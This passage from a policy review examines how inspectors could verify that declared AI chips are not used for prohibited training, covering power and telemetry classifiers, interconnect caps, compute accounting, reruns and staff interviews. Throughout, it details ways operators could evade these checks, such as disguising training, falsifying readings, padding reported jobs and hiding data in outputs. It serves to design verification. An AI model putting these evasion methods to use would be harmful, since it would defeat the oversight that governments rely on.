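Rahman and Tajdari argue that defenders have the advantage overall, since an evader cannot train a model without spending energy on backward passes. They also detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on several chips at once, because the traffic between chips provides more evidence. Both points are strongest for very large runs, where hiding the work would slow it too much, and weaker when the limit is low. The data centre with 100,000 chips in the earlier example would take 7 hours to reach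 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, so a run at a tenth of full speed would still finish in three days. The tests also covered only Nvidia chips, with no more than eight in one machine, and did not include a server answering many users at once, the most common kind of permitted work in a large data centre.

### False alarms

A false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent is a serious problem when nearly all the work is legitimate. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 legitimate jobs and the classifier judges each one once:

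10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 false alarms.

If the operator also runs 10 prohibited training jobs and the classifier flags all of them, only 10 of the 316 alarms, or about 3 per cent, are genuine. If it flags 43 per cent of them, about 1.4 per cent of the alarms are genuine. An inspector who spent half a day on each false alarm would need about 150 working days to clear them.

The real number could be much higher because the 3.06 per cent applies to 30-second windows, and a job may last for days. Ten thousand chips produce 28.8 million such windows a day, so about 880,000 would be false alarms at that rate. Inspectors would have to combine many windows before acting, for example by investigating only chips that the classifier flags for most of an hour. This would remove random errors, but a permitted job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. Inspectors would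 need separate tests to find the error rate for whole jobs.

Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but let more training go undetected. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that didn't want to bother its customers.

Training detected on declared chips may not be a violation. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that an agreement would probably permit some training, such as small runs or models for narrow and safe purposes, so monitors would have to confirm that only approved work was running. Under the draft treaty, a run below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Even a perfect training classifier would flag all of these runs, and inspectors would still have to find out how large each one was.

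### Whether the readings are genuine

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the operator being unable to falsify the readings. They list three necessary protections. The hardware must stop anyone from altering the readings at their source. Each chip must sign its readings with a secret key, so that nobody can substitute readings from another job or an earlier day. Inspectors must be able to confirm that nobody has modified the monitoring software. Without these protections, an operator could defeat even a better classifier by reporting the readings a permitted job would produce.

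Telemetry is easiest to trust when the suspect is a customer who rents chips. The cloud company controls the machines and usually has no reason to falsify the readings, so a national regulator could use telemetry to catch such customers without new hardware. A treaty inspector, however, has to consider that the owner of the machines may be falsifying the readings, possibly with a government's help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that when a method relies on a chip's own counters, the operator controls the chip that produces the readings.

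### Sensors that belong to the inspectors

Inspectors could avoid this problem by attaching their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it was not trained on.

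Software cannot forge these readings, so to hide training an operator has to change the work itself. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the optimiser update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. They wrote the rule to catch that disguise, so the improvement is weak evidence that the method would catch a new one.

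Scher and Thiergart suggest checking for the permitted work instead of looking for signs of training. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were running an approved job, and record its power use as a signature. Afterwards they would check only that the chips' power use stayed close to the signature. This would be harder to evade because hidden training would have to resemble one specific job, not just look unlike training.

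*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect training from the current supplied to one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings and a small model of 168 million weights. The monitor learned only from recordings of declared inference and of the idle chip. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden within a day of inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

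The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would send inspectors more than 1,100 alarms an hour, but one alarm is too few to establish a rate. The chip was also idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, which is statistically consistent with a rate of anywhere from zero to about six an hour.

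The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. Kimpson found that incomplete recordings usually made the monitor raise constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. If an operator corrupted the recordings, however, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. He recommends that inspectors witness the recording and test the monitor with known training. They should also record on several days, because in one check a signature from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. An operator that served many models would need a recording of each.

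An alarm from this kind of monitor means only that a chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

One meter on a data centre's power supply would be much simpler to install than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and a program that follows the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second. With five-minute observations and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. A day has 288 five-minute periods, which implies about three false alarms a day for each data centre.

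The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. These figures are encouraging, but the detection results come from a model of a data centre, not measurements of a real one. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms. The method is designed to detect synchronised training, so it would not detect chips generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

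### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting how the chips are connected. Under an interconnect limit, chips have fast links within small groups, called pods, and very slow links between pods.

In an example with pods of 128 H100s, Scher and Thiergart wanted a cap on each pod's external bandwidth that was high enough for text inference but low enough to slow training about a hundredfold, even if the developer used low-communication training. In this kind of training, each pod works alone for many steps and then shares a compressed summary of its changes to the model. From published experiments, they estimate that pods could synchronise 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time, which would reduce traffic 10,000-fold.

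| Use of a 128-chip pod | Traffic in each direction, per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B | 131 gigabytes |
| The same training with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 megabytes |
| Proposed cap | 125 kilobytes |
| Text inference with the same model | 85 kilobytes |

The cap is one megabit a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. At that rate, a single exchange of gradients in ordinary training would take 75 days, and low-communication training would run at about a hundredth of its normal speed.

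A hundredfold slowdown matters much more for very large runs than for small ones. On the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, it would lengthen a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from 29 days to nearly eight years, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP only from 7 hours to 29 days.

Reinforcement learning weakens the cap further, since generating attempts needs little traffic between pods. If 90 per cent of a run's computing goes on generating attempts, and the cap slows only the other 10 per cent, the run takes

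0.9 + (0.1 × 100) = 10.9

times as long, not 100 times. If generating attempts takes 99 per cent, the run takes only about twice as long. Scher and Thiergart warn of the same problem with any method that spends most of its computing on generating material for the model to learn from.

The cap also restricts permitted work. At one megabit a second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose equipment with a physical switch that would occasionally allow fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours, while cameras and inspections confirm the switch's position. Images, audio and video take up much more space than text, so some pods might have to do without them, and pods that handled them would need closer supervision. Operators could not use capped pods for permitted training that needed more than one pod.

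### A small test of the limits

In July 2026, MIRI published an experimental test of the idea, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026). Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training a model with 8 billion weights produced 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, while text inference produced about 10 kilobytes a second. They recommend a cap of one megabyte a second, eight times the one in Scher and Thiergart's example.

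Text and video generation stayed below this cap. Video needed less traffic than images because the chips spent longer computing each result. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second when the machines received one request every two seconds. That is close to the limit for a very small cluster and nearly six times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Loading a model exceeded the limit, as expected, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest permitting rare bursts or loading models through a server that the inspectors trust.

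Another test used low-communication training, in which the two machines shared their changes only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still caught the run easily, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. If the run took about as long as the ordinary one, its average traffic was around 20 megabytes a second, 20 times the cap. A cap that physically slowed the link would therefore have delayed this run too.

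The test shows that a basic version of the mechanism works, but not that it would withstand a determined cheat. The monitor was software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivial to falsify. The test also used only four chips and small models, so it is a poor guide to a data centre where one model may occupy dozens of chips. An international version would need network equipment that both sides trusted, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had added other connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage to block radio signals.

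### How low-communication training erodes the limits

Researchers are developing low-communication training for ordinary commercial reasons, such as using chips in several places or continuing when one data centre fails. Each improvement makes training traffic more like inference traffic. The evidence that Scher and Thiergart used in 2024 came from small models. In one experiment, a model with 150 million weights performed about as well as usual when groups of chips synchronised every 500 steps. In another, a model with 1.1 billion weights performed slightly worse when they synchronised every 125 steps.

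Later experiments have used larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes one method. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers used this method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, with 236 times less traffic than synchronised training, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre.

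The connections between those regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, at least 2,000 times as much as Scher and Thiergart's cap. Their calculation also allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic, which easily covers a 236-fold one. But a further hundredfold reduction beyond what they allowed for would bring training traffic down to about 131 kilobytes a second, and the cap would hardly slow training. Inspectors could then lower the cap, but only as long as text inference still fit under it. Scher and Thiergart think operators could compress text to less than one bit per token, compared with the 17 bits in their calculation, which would leave room for a much lower cap.

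*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the verification technology vendor Lucid Computing, describes a design meant to make low-communication training harder without such a tight cap. Each pod would be just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. Network equipment would cap each pod's outside traffic, and a router would send each customer's request to a random pod. Pods could not send data directly to one another. The paper's example is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips capped at one gigabit a second. That is a thousand times higher than Scher and Thiergart's cap and would leave ample room for images.

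The design relies on limited memory as well as limited traffic. Most low-communication methods need each group of chips to hold a full copy of the model. Lucid considers a future model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for a current leading model. Training it would take at least 480 terabytes of memory, while one pod has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. Every training step would therefore have to be split across about 36 pods, connected only by slow links that deliver data to the wrong pod most of the time.

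Lucid estimates that this would make training such a model at least 350 times slower, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times slower. These figures may be unreliable because they come from an AI-generated analysis by a company developing the system, and nobody has yet tested it. The estimate also depends heavily on the settings. A cap ten times higher would divide the slowdown by ten, and Lucid estimates the slowdown could be as low as 25-fold if auditors did not control how the pods were assigned to routers.

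Operators would also have to reorganise their work. A pod could only answer requests, so a model would need machines outside it to search the web or run code. Lucid expects this to be manageable for ordinary text services but much more disruptive for research, which often involves changing software on the chips.

Lucid does not claim to prevent training that fits inside one pod, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning. This exception is large if the training limit is low. By Lucid's own figures, one rack can perform about 2.9×10¹⁷ FLOP a second during training, so it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days without exchanging data with another pod. To rule that out, inspectors would have to monitor the chips inside the pod or check its reported work directly, for example by rerunning part of it.

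## Checking that reported work accounts for all the computing

Inspectors can check what chips did more directly if the operator keeps a record of the work. A chip count lists where the chips are, and a work ledger would list the jobs they ran. Scher and Thiergart propose that operators keep such a ledger, let inspectors verify it, and then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.) The method, compute accounting, relies on a balance much like the nuclear one:

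leftover = computing the chips could have done − reported work that inspectors have verified

A material balance can miss uranium that an operator enriches in secret, because the uranium enters and leaves without anyone recording it. A secret training run on declared chips is harder to hide in a work ledger because it takes chip time. A chip that spent an hour on a prohibited run could not have spent the same hour on the job its operator reported.

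Baker and colleagues describe a framework in which the operator reports its jobs in confidence, and inspectors rerun a random sample on chips they trust. The inspectors then add up the computing that all the reported jobs needed and compare the total with an estimate from power meters or other sensors. Rerunning jobs can expose a false report (check 1A) but not a job the operator never reported, so the check for unreported jobs (2A) depends on the total.

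The data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, has 2.4 million chip-hours in a day and can do about 3.46×10²⁴ FLOP. If the verified jobs needed 3.28×10²⁴ FLOP, they account for 2.28 million chip-hours. The remaining 120,000 chip-hours are 5 per cent of the total, equivalent to 5,000 chips working all day on something unknown.

### Reporting work without revealing it

Full records of the work would contain the developer's weights and code and its customers' messages, so the operator keeps them and gives inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. When inspectors later choose a job to check, the operator has to produce records that match the hash it sent at the time, so it can't rewrite a report after learning which one they want.

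An operator could still leave a job out of its report. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes placing a recording device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device would send inspectors a hash of everything that passed, and they could later ask the operator to explain any part of the traffic. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre would give the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator could confirm that the device sent only hashes. The design aims to stop the results of a secret job from leaving the building, but it would not stop the job itself.

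Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping customers' data for a month would add around 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because some AI companies offer customers a service that retains no data. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small customers, letting large ones keep their own records, or deleting records within days if inspectors find nothing wrong. But quick deletion would leave inspectors less time to act on a tip.

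### Rerunning a sample

Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights partway through training. To check a training run, an inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training steps from the earlier one with the reported code and data, and compares the result with the later one. To check inference, the inspector gives the reported model the same prompts and compares the outputs. Many scientific simulations also save their state at intervals, so they can be checked in the same way as training runs.

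Suppose a fraction *f* of the reported segments is false and inspectors rerun *n* segments at random. Their chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of segments are false, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of including at least one false segment. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors need about 3,000 samples to bring it back to 95 per cent. The formula doesn't include the size of the data centre, so a larger site needs more samples only if a smaller share of its segments is false.

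If the training limit is low, an operator could hide a prohibited run by falsifying a small share of its reported work. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, is 0.08 per cent of what the example data centre can do in a year. If the operator covered the run with false reports and all segments were the same size, inspectors would have to rerun about 3,800 segments a year for a 95 per cent chance of picking a false one. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to rerun 37.

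The formula also assumes that rerunning a job exposes any false report that inspectors pick, which is harder to guarantee. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors have to establish both that the reported job gives the reported result and that nobody could have produced the records without doing the job. For the second point, they list extra checks, such as requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data. Researchers have done only a few experiments on these checks, and a new kind of forgery might defeat them. Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because the model generates its own training data during the run, so nobody can randomize the order beforehand.

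### Results that do not repeat exactly

An honest operator's job may also fail to repeat exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can affect the result. A machine that kept three significant figures would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, rounding 100.4 down each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, rounding 100.8 up. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are handling together. *MarginGate* (2026) describes how such a tiny difference can change a model's output when the two most likely next tokens have almost the same score. Every later token may then differ too.

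*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they had set it to always choose the most likely token. An inspector who required identical answers would therefore often accuse honest operators.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by checking one token at a time. The inspector feeds the whole reported answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks which token the copy would have chosen at each position with the same random numbers. For honest work, the copy chose the same token more than 98 per cent of the time. When the choices differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The check also takes less computing than generating the answer again, because a model processes existing text three to five times faster than it generates new text.

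The test is accurate enough to catch a substituted model. When the provider secretly used a version compressed to 4-bit weights, the test distinguished it almost perfectly from the real model within 300 tokens. It was less effective at detecting a small change to a larger model's randomness setting when the inspector and the provider used different types of chip.

However, even a small error rate lets an operator hide some data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that after such a check, an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, compared with a maximum of about 17. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the operator controls every answer and that all the chips are busy, but it is a good reason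 to want exact repetition.

Inference may be exactly repeatable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on Nvidia chips with ordinary software. The results were identical to the last bit as long as the test kept the same conditions, including the chip type, the software versions, the way the model was split across chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the operator would have to record one extra whole number for each step. Some software for compressed models did not give identical results because it adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

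Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip without using any of them, so an inspector could avoid having to trust the operator's brand of hardware. The program is slow, and the largest test was one full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as much computing as using them. Even so, an inspector who checked one request in a million would need only about 1 per cent as much computing as the operator.

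Methods for checking training by rerunning it are less developed than those for inference. When Cankaya posted a design for a complete verification system, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), one reader objected that exact repetition would be extremely hard to maintain across every program in a large training run, though the reader later accepted that it was feasible for inference. Cankaya agreed that the two problems are very different, and suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. That order suits a site that is supposed to do only inference, but at a site permitted to train, inspectors would most need to verify the training reports, which are the hardest to check by rerunning the work.

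A failed rerun does not prove that the operator cheated, since a software bug or a faulty chip could cause it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then rerun many more jobs from the same site, then ask to see more of the operator's code. In an extreme case, they could ask the operator to switch off the chips while they investigate. Cankaya warns that both sides need to agree on such a procedure in advance. The checks will deter nobody if operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation.

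### Comparing the work with the capacity

Once inspectors trust the reports, they have to estimate how much computing the site did in total, because no sensor measures this directly. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate it, based on time, energy and power patterns.

Electricity meters can show how many hours each chip was busy. Inspectors then work out how many hours the verified jobs should have taken:

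chip-hours accounted for = verified FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

The difficulty is utilisation, which Baker and colleagues put anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job and the engineering. If inspectors assume 40 per cent and the operator secretly reaches 45, it can finish its reported work in about 89 per cent of the expected time and use the other 11 per cent for something else. If they assume 50 per cent and an honest operator manages only 40, a fifth of its chip-hours will look unexplained. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a rate close to the best achievable in practice and giving less efficient operators technical help to reach it.

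With the energy approach, inspectors estimate how many operations a chip has done from its power use. The estimate depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data moves in and out of memory, the clock speed and the temperature. Weather also has a small effect, and Meta's engineers saw the speed of a training run vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Training often repeats calculations to save memory, so the chips do more operations than the model needs, and inspectors would have to limit how much repetition an operator could claim. Inference normally has no such repetition, so the method suits it better.

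The third approach counts a chip-hour as accounted for if the chip's power pattern matches the reported job, as in the monitor Kimpson tested on one H200. This approach doesn't require estimating total operations, but it fails if an operator can produce the expected pattern while doing less of the reported work.

With any of the three, inspectors who metered only the whole building would have to subtract the power for cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which adds error. Measuring each chip is more precise but may require changes to server design.

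Any error in the estimate gives an operator room for unreported work. The table shows how long the example data centre would need for a training run if it could use the unexplained share of its computing without inspectors noticing.

| Unexplained share | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 days | 145 days |
| 5% | 6 days | 19 months |
| 1% | 29 days | 8 years |
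| 0.1% | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A 5 per cent error equals the work of 5,000 chips, or 2×10¹⁸ FLOP a second. Accounting with that error would make a run of 10²⁶ FLOP very slow but would hardly hinder one of 10²⁴. To rule out the smaller run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.08 per cent of the site's computing, and changes in temperature alone can cause a larger error than that.

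More reruns would not solve this problem. About 3,000 can show that no more than 0.1 per cent of the reports are false, but the estimate of total computing may still be wrong by several per cent. Baker and colleagues accept this limitation and consider external sensors most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern. They add that small amounts will become a greater concern over time, because developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of ability.

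An operator could also shrink the leftover by exaggerating how much computing its permitted jobs needed. It might report the same job several times or include calculations that have no effect on the result. Inspectors can search for near-identical jobs, review the code, and check whether a model performs as well as its reported training would predict. Baker and colleagues think useless calculations in the code would be the hardest kind of padding to detect. A padded job can still give the right answer when rerun, so inspectors also need to judge whether the job was a sensible way to get that answer.

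Cankaya proposes accounting for memory as well as time. Inspectors would fill a machine's spare memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine with a second model hidden in memory would not have room for all the data, so its answers would be wrong or late. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives hours, so an operator would lose working time at every check.

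### Where to rerun the work

Inspectors won't trust a rerun on the operator's machines, and the operator won't send its weights to the inspectors' machines. A Lawfare article describes the general aim as letting one side run an agreed program on private data and prove the result to the other side, which sees only the result.

Baker and colleagues suggest a small trusted cluster for this purpose. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the operator would control the surrounding room, supervise the work and limit what information left. The cluster's only output might be a yes or a no. Scher and Thiergart call computing that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya notes that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and never succeeded with anything beyond very simple chips.

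Cankaya's design therefore uses three small clusters instead of a jointly trusted chip. They would sit in a sealed room inside the operator's data centre, one trusted by the operator's government, one by the inspectors' government and one by a third party. Each would run the same check on the same records, and a result would leave the room only if all three agreed. A dishonest cluster could still leak one bit of information by disagreeing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

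Full models are easier to protect in such a room than ideas. A hidden leak of one kilobit a second would take about 35 years to transmit a 140-gigabyte model, but less than half a minute to transmit a page of notes on a new training method. Operators are therefore likely to worry more about their algorithms than their weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it, could remove the need for a shared room. They are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues report a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation. Repeating both steps for each token of a 2,000-token answer would take about six weeks. Cankaya is more optimistic because he assumes that one pass can cover a whole answer and that operators would prove only a sample of answers. By his estimate,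 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent sure that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's answers were false. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) is designed for the services that companies already run, and its proofs would hide the model's weights, size and any hidden prompts. Each proof shows only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, not which chips did the work. Inspectors could use these proofs to verify reported inference, but they would still have to add up the site's total computing to find out whether the chips did anything else.

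### Chips that record their own work

Inspectors could have each chip record its own work rather than estimate that work from outside. Many chips have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with approved software. Baker and colleagues suggest using it to install software that issues a signed certificate for each job, stating whether the job was training or inference and where the chip held the weights and data. The chip would also keep a permanent count of its certificates, so inspectors would notice if an operator withheld one. Alternatively, a chip could lose some of its functions until the operator handed over the certificates.

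Such a system could be much more precise than a power meter because nobody would have to infer what the chip was doing, but it would depend entirely on the chip's own security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and trusted start-up technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under a treaty, each side might also suspect the chip's designer of helping the other.

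Simpler versions of the idea already exist. Tina Morrison of EQTYLab describes software built into new Nvidia and Intel chips that issues tamper-proof certificates for AI processes (Morrison (2025), in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*). EQTYLab used it to certify the development and test results of one model, and Morrison says certification adds 10 per cent to the cost of the computing. The product seems useful for a hospital regulator dealing with a company that wants to prove its honesty. Certifying the work of a government that is trying to break the chip is much harder, and the demonstration did not test this.

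### Asking the staff

Data centre staff could tell inspectors things that no sensor measures, such as the purpose of a job. Baker and colleagues propose regular interviews in which an inspector shows an employee the parts of the employer's report about their work and asks whether those parts are accurate. An engineer who knows nothing about a prohibited run might still notice that a project reported as using 20,000 chips had only ever used 15,000. All the employees would visit the inspectors' office for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't identify an informant from a long meeting.

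Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If 50 people know about a violation and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will. With five people, the chance is 23 per cent. A careful violator would involve only a few loyal people and watch them closely, which would also lower each person's chance of revealing the violation. Misusing declared chips may also need fewer accomplices than diverting them to a hidden site, since nobody has to build, supply or guard a second building.

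Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs. If AI agents wrote the code for a prohibited run and managed it, only a few executives and technicians might be involved. Inspectors would then learn less from interviews, although they could still question the staff who allocate chips to projects.

### What works in late 2026

Researchers have made much more progress on checking individual reports than on checking that the reports are complete.

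| Part of the system | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning inference | Tests by Karvonen and colleagues and by Cankaya on openly available models | A trial between rival parties on a commercial service |
| Rerunning training | A few small experiments | A method for the largest runs and for reinforcement learning |
| Recording traffic | A software simulation at 39 megabits a second | A working device; a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second |
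| Estimating total computing | Power readings from single chips and simulated data centres | A published test that compares a real site's total with its verified work |
| Rerunning work in a jointly secured room | Designs | A prototype |
| Certificates from chips | Commercial products for cooperative users | Hardware that a hostile owner cannot break |
| Interviews and rewards for informants | Established practice in other fields | A scheme for AI agreements |

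This work is at an early stage. For example, the simulated power readings that Kimpson and colleagues used to test their data-centre meter came from a model that other researchers had built to study the stability of electricity grids. In June 2026 Cankaya described research on resource accounting as ongoing and not yet published.

Some of the gaps should be cheap to close. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. A realistic trial could start with one server running inference, one recording device and one machine for reruns. Showing that such a system can withstand a hostile government would take longer. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. They think interviews and whistleblower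 schemes are the measures governments could introduce soonest.

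## Which failure matters more

Every check on AI chips costs money, needs access and reveals some information, so governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to decide which failure to guard against first. The right choice depends mostly on the size of the training run they want to prevent. A state could break a low limit on training size with either hidden or declared chips, but breaking a high limit takes so many chips that they would be very difficult to hide, so the state would be more likely to misuse chips it has declared.

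### The case for finding the chips first

In Scher and Thiergart's plan, inspectors would first find the AI chips, then set aside the sites that couldn't support a large training run, and then check what the remaining sites were doing. They can't check a chip they haven't found, because they can't clamp a probe to it or rerun its work. If a state hid 10,000 chips, inspectors would learn nothing about them even by perfectly monitoring all its other chips.

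Finding the chips is also more urgent than monitoring them. If inspectors know where a chip is, they can fit a sensor to it in three years, once engineers have built one that both sides trust. But a chip that leaves the supply chain without a record becomes harder to trace each time someone resells it. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the methods they review to need years of research, whereas inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now.

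Governments that can't check the work at a data centre can also take the crude step of making the operator switch it off, but only if they have found the site. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes this option.

American export controls have mostly followed the same logic, since they restrict which companies and countries can receive advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart think this could help a future treaty, because if export controls keep most AI chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to take part for verification to work.

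Inspectors therefore need a good chip count before they can rely on anything else, but that doesn't mean they should keep working on the count until it is nearly perfect. The last few chips will probably be much harder to find than the first few, and in the meantime someone could be training a prohibited model on the declared chips.

### The case for checking use first

Rahman and Tajdari argue that registering and locating chips is not enough unless the regulator understands what the chips are doing. Their experiments test ways to detect training and don't compare the dangers of the two failures, but simple arithmetic supports giving priority to prohibited use.

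A fairly good search for hidden chips can leave less room for cheating than fairly good accounting of the work done on declared ones. Suppose a state has 1 million H100-equivalents and inspectors locate 99 per cent of them, leaving 10,000 hidden. If compute accounting leaves 5 per cent of the work on the other 990,000 chips unexplained, that is the work of 49,500 chips, nearly five times the capacity of the hidden ones. To make the two gaps equal, inspectors would have to account for all but about 1 per cent of the declared computing, which is more precise than current methods seem likely to allow.

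Owners also have a commercial reason to declare most of their chips, because a secret data centre can't openly sell its services. Misusing declared chips is easier to start than setting up a hidden site, because the operator already has the building, electricity and staff. The operator can also go back to permitted work as soon as the run ends.

On the other hand, a hidden chip is more useful to a cheat than a declared one. It can train all day for years without disguise, while an operator who misuses declared chips has to avoid detection every day of the run. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguising the work also slows it down. So a gap five times as large on declared chips probably still gives a cheat more useful computing, but perhaps not five times as much.

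### How the training limit changes the answer

The table shows how long the same state would need to complete a prohibited run using a given share of its million chips, whether it hid them or misused them in place. As in the earlier examples, each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling.

| Share of chips | Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
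|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 5% | 50,000 | 70 megawatts | 14 hours | 58 days | 19 months |
| 20% | 200,000 | 280 megawatts | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 145 days |

Both failures are serious at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A state could reach that limit in 90 days with about 320 chips, or 0.03 per cent of its stock. They would draw about 450 kilowatts, which many ordinary buildings can supply. No published method can find every group of chips that small, and no method of compute accounting is accurate to 0.03 per cent. A government that insisted on this limit would need both kinds of check to be more precise than either is now, or would have to keep most of the chips switched off.

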